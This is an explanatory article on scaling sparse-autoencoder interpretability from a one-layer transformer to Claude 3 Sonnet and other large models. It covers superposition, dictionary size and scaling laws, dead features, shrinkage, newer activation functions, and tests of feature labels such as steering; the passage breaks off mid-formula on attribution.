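# Scaling sparse-autoencoder interpretability from a one-layer transformer to frontier models

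## The one-layer experiment and the doubts about larger models

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a combination of many parts, few of them active at once. People can often read those parts as concepts, such as a language or a kind of computer code, so researchers use the method in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Most of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed that the method works on a language model with a single layer. Less than eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported readable parts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Until then it was unclear whether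 the method would work on a model that large, and most of the reasons for doubt appear in the one-layer paper.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each step. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are made of stacked blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately through a row of neurons. Every block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later blocks read. A model's activations are the numbers it computes inside a layer for a given token.

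Studying activations one neuron at a time, by looking at the text that makes each one fire, often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one learns little from knowing that it fired.

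The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions almost perpendicular to one another. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that if there are more concepts than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per concept. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, an active concept also produces a faint signal for several others. This interference is tolerable if most concepts are absent most of the time.

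In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions. They trained the networks on synthetic lists of numbers rather than language. Each number stood for a made-up concept, and was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. With five concepts and two dimensions, when the concepts were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare enough, it represented all five, and arranged them in a regular pentagon if they were equally important. Because the researchers had invented the concepts, they could check exactly how the network represented them. But they also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize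 to real networks".

The 2023 model was small too, but it was a real language model, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and code. Nobody had a list of its true concepts to check against.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models that had no superposition. They gave this up because polysemantic neurons can give a lower loss even without superposition, as a model with one neuron shows. Suppose four situations, A to D, occur equally often, each calls for a different next token, and the neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly for A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. So the team turned to taking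 an ordinary model and finding the directions afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns the activations into a longer list of numbers:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $n$ activations for one token, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts first. The matrix $W_e$ has $m$ rows, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Each row holds the weights for one learned unit, called a feature, and the weighted sum measures how strongly that feature's pattern is present. The vector $\mathbf{b}_e$ shifts each sum up or down, which sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The result, $\mathbf{f}$, lists the strengths of the $m$ features, most of which are zero.

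The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results and adds the offset back. The full set of features is the autoencoder's dictionary, and $m$ is its size.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

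$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1\Big)$$

$X$ is the set of training samples and $|X|$ is their number. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of all feature strengths, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of $W_d$ all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

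Neither term depends on what a feature means, so the readability of the features is an empirical finding, and it surprised some of the people who first tried the method. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge built synthetic activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reports that the autoencoder recovered the true directions, although they had thought it might find others that rebuilt the data equally well. Their results on the MLP layers of a small six-layer language model looked different enough from the synthetic case that they called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

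A case with two neurons shows both why recovery is possible and where it breaks down. Let the neurons take positive or negative values, and let three features have directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0),\quad \mathbf{d}_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \mathbf{d}_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Elhage and colleagues identify this arrangement as optimal for three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions. If the three directions are the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder, and the offsets are zero, the encoder takes the inner product of the activations with each direction. The inner product of any two different directions is −½.

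Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 2. The activations are (2, 0), and the three inner products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the encoder returns (2, 0, 0), the correct feature strengths, even though three features share two neurons.

Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2. The activations are $2\mathbf{d}_1+2\mathbf{d}_2=(1,\sqrt3)$, and the inner products are 1, 1 and −2, so the encoder returns (1, 1, 0). It detects both features and leaves the third at zero, but it gives each active feature half its true strength, because each subtracts 1 from the other's inner product. If all three features are active at strength 2, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the encoder detects none of them.

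How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%.

In the second case, an algorithm that searched for the sparsest exact combination would have found the right strengths, 2 and 2. Bricken and colleagues tried several such classical methods but preferred the cruder autoencoder because it works on very large samples and closely resembles an MLP layer in form. A stronger algorithm might recover structure that the model cannot use.

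### What the 2023 experiment found

The transformer had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues called it in some sense the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. They ran it on a large public collection of text and trained autoencoders on about 8 billion samples of the MLP layer's activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. During training, they periodically reset features that had stopped firing, using inputs the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for each neuron.

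One of these features fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of all tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, an enrichment of more than 600 times. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic script. The autoencoder's training loss contains no information about the model's output, so the match between the text that activates the feature and the feature's effect on the output is a check on the interpretation. No single neuron does the same job. The neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

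The feature tends not to fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. Larger dictionaries produce more of these narrow, related features, an effect known as feature splitting.

Arabic script is an easy case, and the authors said they had picked it for that reason. To get a fairer sample, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. His 14-point scale covered how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the triggering text and the effect on the output. He saw examples from the whole range of activity, since many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when they are most active. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. A gap that large is hard to explain as noise, but all 412 ratings,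 across 162 features and neurons, came from one rater, who was also an author.

Readable features might still capture only a small part of what the layer does, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's reduction in loss, and the dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. These percentages somewhat overstate the method's success. The zero point is a model with its MLP layer switched off, and Bricken and colleagues noted that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reaches similarly high figures. They also expected each further percent to take more features than the one before.

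The team then trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and built a dictionary for it. They matched each feature in the first model to the feature in the second whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run, though this is a weak test because the two models had the same design and training data. The team also ran a control on a model with shuffled weights to measure how much of the structure came from the text alone.

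Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the core experiment on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. But more than half of the features were in a cluster that almost never fired, and nearly all the features in that cluster had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

In a parallel project, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied deeper models. They worked mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers, and of the larger Pythia-410M. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict when the feature would fire. Judged by the accuracy of these predictions, the features were more interpretable than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical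 methods. This advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. Results for MLP layers were mixed, and many of the features there were dead, meaning they never fired. The reconstructions also lost a good deal of information. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, from 25 to 40.

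### The reasons for doubt

In a one-layer transformer, the MLP activations pass only through fixed matrices and a normalisation step before becoming scores for each possible next token. A feature therefore raises or lowers those scores almost in proportion to its own strength. Bricken and colleagues chose the model partly because this made the effects of features so easy to read. They also noted that this design further encourages the network to store concepts as linear directions, so success with it is weaker evidence about networks with many layers, where later layers can transform and combine features nonlinearly.

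Another worry was that an autoencoder can learn a feature only for a concept that appears often enough in its training data. Elhage and colleagues had observed that language models contain information about people of modest public standing, including some of the researchers themselves, whose names presumably turn up far less than once in a million tokens. In 8 billion samples, a concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 8,000 times, and one that occurs once in a billion appears eight times. Even for the one-layer model, larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features, so some had not yet been found. Bricken and colleagues thought that for a frontier model, the autoencoder's training might have to cover a substantial fraction of the model's own training text.

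Then there was the bill. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already described the task for a large language model as "massive", a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens that one would have to break down into perhaps a thousand times as many parts. Bricken and colleagues put a figure on a milder case. Take a single MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide and a dictionary 100 times as large, which makes one million features. The encoder needs one weight for each pair of neuron and feature:

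$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10 \text{ billion}$$

The decoder needs as many parameters as the encoder, which brings the total to about 20 billion, compared with about 134 million for the largest autoencoder in the one-layer study. This autoencoder would cover only one of the larger model's dozens of layers. With the extra data included, the researchers considered it plausible that training the autoencoder could cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. Nobody knew how the right dictionary size or the amount of data needed would grow with model size.

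The remaining problem was that no one had a trusted measure of success, and more money would not have solved it. The team described working without one as "wandering in the dark". The loss combines two goals in a proportion that the researcher chooses. The team had hoped to use a measure based on information theory, but it did not track how interpretable the features seemed. Instead, they read features by eye, counted how many were live and how often they fired, checked the reconstruction error, and tested on synthetic data. They trusted human judgment most, but people cannot evaluate millions of features by hand. Having a language model simulate 100,000 features over a single passage of 4,096 tokens would have cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the time.

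Anthropic's researchers were still optimistic. The results of Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the method works in somewhat larger models, and Anthropic had unpublished early results that agreed. Cunningham and colleagues had also found that their autoencoders needed orders of magnitude less computing power than the original models, though their dictionaries were far smaller than a frontier model would require. Feature splitting was also somewhat reassuring, because if a small dictionary gives a coarse but fair summary of a larger one, nobody has to guess the true number of concepts. Above all, the researchers believed that much of what remained was a problem of scale and engineering, which frontier AI companies are good at. Anthropic's public announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, went further, calling the next primary obstacle "engineering rather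 than science".

That was true of the 20 billion parameters, but less clearly true of the near-linear output or the missing measure of success. Looking back in 2024, Templeton and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of doubt. The method might fail on large models for practical engineering reasons, or because large models work in a fundamentally different way. Researchers could find out which, if either, was true only by trying the method on a large model.

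## How computing power and dictionary size decide which features are found

Templeton and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. Anthropic did not disclose its exact size. The autoencoder still had one encoder layer and one decoder layer, but the team changed which activations it read and how the loss penalised active features.

### Changes to the autoencoder

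The one-layer experiment used the activations of the MLP layer. For Sonnet, the team used the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so each feature needs fewer weights and less compute. The team also suspected that a large model spreads some concepts over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. An autoencoder trained on a single MLP layer would capture only part of such a concept, whereas the residual stream adds the parts together. This only partly solves the problem, because the residual stream at the halfway point still lacks anything that later layers contribute. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

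The new loss was:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\|_2\Big]$$

Here $f_i$ is the number the encoder gives for feature $i$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is that feature's column in the decoder, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over training samples. The one-layer experiment fixed every column's length at 1 so that rescaling could not lower the penalty. The new penalty makes this constraint unnecessary, because halving $f_i$ and doubling the length of $\mathbf{w}_i$ changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. A feature's strength is now the product of $f_i$ and the length of $\mathbf{w}_i$.

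The autoencoders' training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining text. It contained no images and none of the chat-formatted conversations that Anthropic used in Sonnet's later training.

### Choosing the size with scaling laws

The team had to decide how many features to train and for how long. The compute a run needs grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, more features mean fewer steps. The best split depends on what counts as a good dictionary, which still had no trusted measure. The team used the training loss, with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead ones. They called this measure imperfect and had little confidence that it was the best one.

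Because the team had a loss to minimise, they could use a standard procedure from language-model training. They trained many autoencoders with different numbers of features and training steps, and found which combination gave the lowest loss at each computing budget. That lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in computing power, so each tenfold increase in the budget cut the loss by about the same proportion. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to set the number of steps for the largest run, and a similar trend to narrow down its learning rate.

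*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 OpenAI study by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, called this way of choosing a size "arguably unprincipled". A larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily, so errors at different sizes are not comparable. An infinite dictionary with one feature for every possible activation would reconstruct every activation without explaining anything. Anthropic also warned about relying on such measures, after a different sparsity penalty improved them but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons the team did not know. A scaling law therefore shows how to get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, but people still have to examine the features to judge whether they are interpretable.

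The three dictionaries came out as follows. The last column multiplies the size by the share of features that were not dead.

| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. The team counted a feature as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of the dead features may work but fire rarely. A feature that fires on average once in 20 million tokens would probably be counted as dead. With all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

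### Which concepts get a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To check whether a concept had a feature, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then described what activates each feature, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

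They then ran a larger test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and estimated how often each name occurs in the training text. Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have one was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the three dictionaries this works out as follows:

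$$\frac{1}{1.0\text{ million}},\qquad \frac{1}{2.7\text{ million}},\qquad \frac{1}{11.7\text{ million}}$$

The largest dictionary has features for about half of the concepts that occur a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided. If the pattern continues, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features, 85 times as many as the largest one had.

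A simple model explains why frequency matters so much. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that each concept is either present at strength 1 or absent, and that all concepts have perpendicular directions. If concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and has no feature, it adds an error of 1 each time it appears. A dedicated feature replaces that error with a penalty of $\lambda$, which is less than 1 in this model. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by

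$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

and an autoencoder with $N$ features reaches the lowest loss by covering the $N$ most common concepts. The link to one over $N$ may come from Zipf's law, the tendency of the $n$th most common item in a collection to be about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. The rarest concept to get a feature would then have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues offered this connection as speculation.

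The researchers could not tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training text or in Sonnet's, because the two were so similar. A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City.

Larger dictionaries use some of their extra features for new concepts and others to divide existing features into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In the one-layer experiment, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary split it into one feature for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. In Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.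 The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, where the smallest had none.

### Whether any dictionary is the right one

The features change with the size of the dictionary, which raises the question of which set the model uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information.

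Large dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could cover them with six features, but each coloured shape would activate two. With nine features, one for each combination, each coloured shape would activate only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even though the combination adds no information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The team also gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time,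 compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and the team did not test dictionaries as large as Sonnet's.

The features found also depend on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They paired up the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions nearly agreed. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so a single run misses concepts that another run would find.

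The figure for Sonnet is hard to estimate. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on strengths, like Anthropic's, were more stable than the newer kind that gave the 30%, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Sonnet's largest has 256 times as many features as the one on Llama. Later work suggests the instability is less damaging than it looked. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly fire on rare surface patterns and have little effect individually. In a synthetic test, different runs found the same small region of activation space but divided it into features differently.

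Michaud and colleagues raise a problem that would get worse with scale. Some concepts may occupy a curved surface, or manifold, instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle in GPT-2. An autoencoder can keep lowering its loss slightly by covering a circle with more and narrower features, and if the circle is common enough, this may pay better than learning a rare concept. Suppose the frequency of the $i$th concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ features. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that get any features grows only as

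$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

The simulation shows what could happen, but the paper leaves open whether it happens in real models. The small value of $\beta$ came from hollow spheres, on which every point has the same strength. When strength also varied, which the paper describes as more realistic, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension.

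The usual reply to all three findings is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. One feature for San Francisco and eleven narrower ones are both fair descriptions. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition". This is a good defence of the features an autoencoder finds, but it gives less support to the older hope of listing everything a model represents, because the model may represent concepts for which the dictionary has no feature.

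### Shrinkage and the newer activation functions

The loss that Anthropic used for Sonnet also distorts the features it finds. Because the penalty grows with a feature's strength, training pushes every strength below its true value, an effect known as shrinkage. Take a single active feature with a direction of length 1 and true strength $s$. If the autoencoder reports $f$, the loss is

$$(s-f)^2+\lambda f$$

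which is lowest at $f = s-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 5$, a feature of strength 10 comes out as 7.5, and a feature weaker than 2.5 comes out as zero. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders, and that more computing power would not help.

The newer designs limit the number of active features without penalising their strength. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest features on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. To test for shrinkage, they kept the same features active in trained autoencoders and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These tended to be higher than the strengths the ReLU autoencoders had produced, but showed no such bias for TopK. TopK's drawback is that it gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated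 the text. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths.

### Autoencoders for other large models

In June 2024, a month after the Sonnet paper, Gao and colleagues published results from a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features. They had trained it on 40 billion tokens of residual-stream activations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Only 7% of the features were dead by the same 10-million-token test, which leaves about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size. Without countermeasures, they had seen up to 90% of features die. Most of the reduction came from initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trained dead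 features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

With the number of active features fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. When the team replaced GPT-4's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Many of the GPT-4 features still fired on unrelated inputs.

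Since then, the large public releases have covered more layers with much smaller dictionaries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, partly because few researchers outside industry could afford to train a full set. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 features for most work on behavioural traits. Training also included a step to counter feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on a case that a narrower feature has taken over. For example, a feature for words that start with L might not fire on "lion" because a narrower feature covers that word.

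In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on all layers of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. Almost all of the autoencoders had a negligible number of dead features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open collections of autoencoders, including these three, and all five use TopK or JumpReLU.

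Nobody has shown that the frequency rule from Sonnet holds for these models. If it does, a dictionary of 262,000 features would cover concepts that occur at least about once in 262,000 tokens, but would miss most of the rare concepts that the largest Sonnet dictionary covered.

### The cost of finding every feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

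Their own findings show why the compute needed for training rises so fast. If an autoencoder must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute is proportional to features times data, so it would grow as the square of the number of features. Going from 11.7 million live features to a billion would multiply it by about 7,000, for one layer. Gao and colleagues found slower growth on GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed to finish training rose as dictionary size to the power of 0.65. At that rate, compute would increase by a factor of about 1,500. But they noted that this trend must eventually break, because each feature would have almost no examples to learn from.

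In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) held the length of training fixed and varied how many distinct activations the autoencoder saw, replaying a smaller stored set many times. Beyond a certain point, fresh activations hardly improved the reconstruction, so replay cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64, in one case from 9.5 terabytes to about 150 gigabytes. At the largest training budget, the number of distinct activations needed doubled with each doubling of the dictionary, from at least 20 million for 16,000 features to at least 160 million for 128,000. This fits the assumption that data must grow in proportion to features, though the dictionaries tested were hundreds of times smaller than Sonnet's largest.

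Replay reduces storage and the work of generating activations, but it does not reduce the number of training steps. Nor can the autoencoder learn a concept from replay if the stored set lacks it. If samples were independent, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would be missing from a set of 160 million activations about 85% of the time. Its absence would barely affect the reconstruction score, because a concept that rare adds very little to the average error.

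The clearest efficiency gain since 2024 has come from reducing the number of dead features, but this gain is limited. Reviving every dead feature in the largest Sonnet dictionary would have nearly tripled the number of live ones, which is a small improvement if the dictionary is several orders of magnitude short of the features it needs.

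## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

A person or a language model labels each feature after training, usually based on the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. A label can fit those passages and still be wrong, because the feature may also fire on unrelated text, fail to fire on other text that the label covers, or change the model's output in ways unrelated to the label. Each of these problems needs its own test, and several groups have examined whether such tests can distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones.

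### When a feature fires

The Arabic feature in the one-layer model was easy to check because a program can recognise Arabic characters, but no program can recognise discussions of neuroscience so simply. Templeton and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family as Sonnet, compare the text with the label. This measured specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. Opus gave a 0 if the label had nothing to do with the passage, and a 1 if the connection was vague or was to a part of the passage away from the words on which the feature fired. A 2 meant that the label was loosely connected to those words, and a 3 meant that it cleanly identified them.

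The team tested four features, which they had labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Opus graded how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations of each feature. The text matched closely where a feature fired strongly, and the grades fell as the activations got weaker. The bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which hole a part goes through. These weak activations might reflect a looser connection to the concept, or the autoencoder might separate related features imperfectly. The team chose these four features because their labels were simple, so the result shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

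Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its label. Measuring it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and the true concept may be narrower than the label. They did a basic check with the Golden Gate Bridge, though a famous bridge is about as easy a case as Arabic script. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and in each one the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained no images.

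*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test that works on many features at once. The test collects 15 passages that activate a feature, has a language model write similar ones, and measures the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of new passages that activate it. Some features with readable examples had only moderate or low sensitivity. In preliminary experiments, giving the language model the feature's automatic label as well as the examples made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The labels apparently led the model away from what the examples had in common.

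One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption*. The sparsity penalty explains why a feature for words that start with L can miss "lion". Suppose that "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the word "lion" contains both at strength 1. With a separate feature for each, the penalty on that word is $2\lambda$. But the autoencoder can also give the "lion" feature a direction that combines the two:

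$$\mathbf{d}_{L}+\mathbf{d}_{\text{lion}}=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{\mathbf{d}_{L}+\mathbf{d}_{\text{lion}}}{\sqrt2}$$

One feature at strength $\sqrt2$ now gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The L feature has to stay at zero on "lion", or the reconstruction would include the letter twice. A specificity test cannot reveal that the L feature misses "lion", because its label is correct whenever it fires. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

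### What a feature does to the output

A feature could fire on a concept and still have no effect on the model's output. The usual test is steering, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They changed one feature in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and let the later layers run on the result. Because everything else cancels, this amounts to

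$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's original strength, $c$ is the chosen one and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, with length 1. They did this at every token.

The researchers usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting results, and typically tried values between −10 and 10 times its maximum on the training text. They suspected this was because several related features are normally active together, whereas steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

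When the team set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. They had based the label only on text where the feature fires and then steered on prompts where it does not, so the procedure did not guarantee that the label would match the effect. Still, steering at such extreme values shows what the feature's direction can do to the output, and is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

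The code-error feature is a more demanding example. It fires on a Python function that misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt", and on the same mistake in C and Scheme. It does not fire on the same misspelling in a request for walking directions, so it is not a general typo detector. It also fires on other code errors, such as division by zero and invalid function inputs. With the feature set to three times its maximum activation, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no bug. With it set to −5 times the maximum, Sonnet gave the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. In one case it also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the details of the prompt. The team suspected that many other features represent other kinds of coding error.

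Steering shows that a feature can influence an answer, but researchers often want to know which features produced a particular answer. For this they use ablation, which sets a feature to zero at one token and measures how the model's prediction changes. Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token, so the team often narrowed the list first with a cheaper estimate called attribution:

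$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

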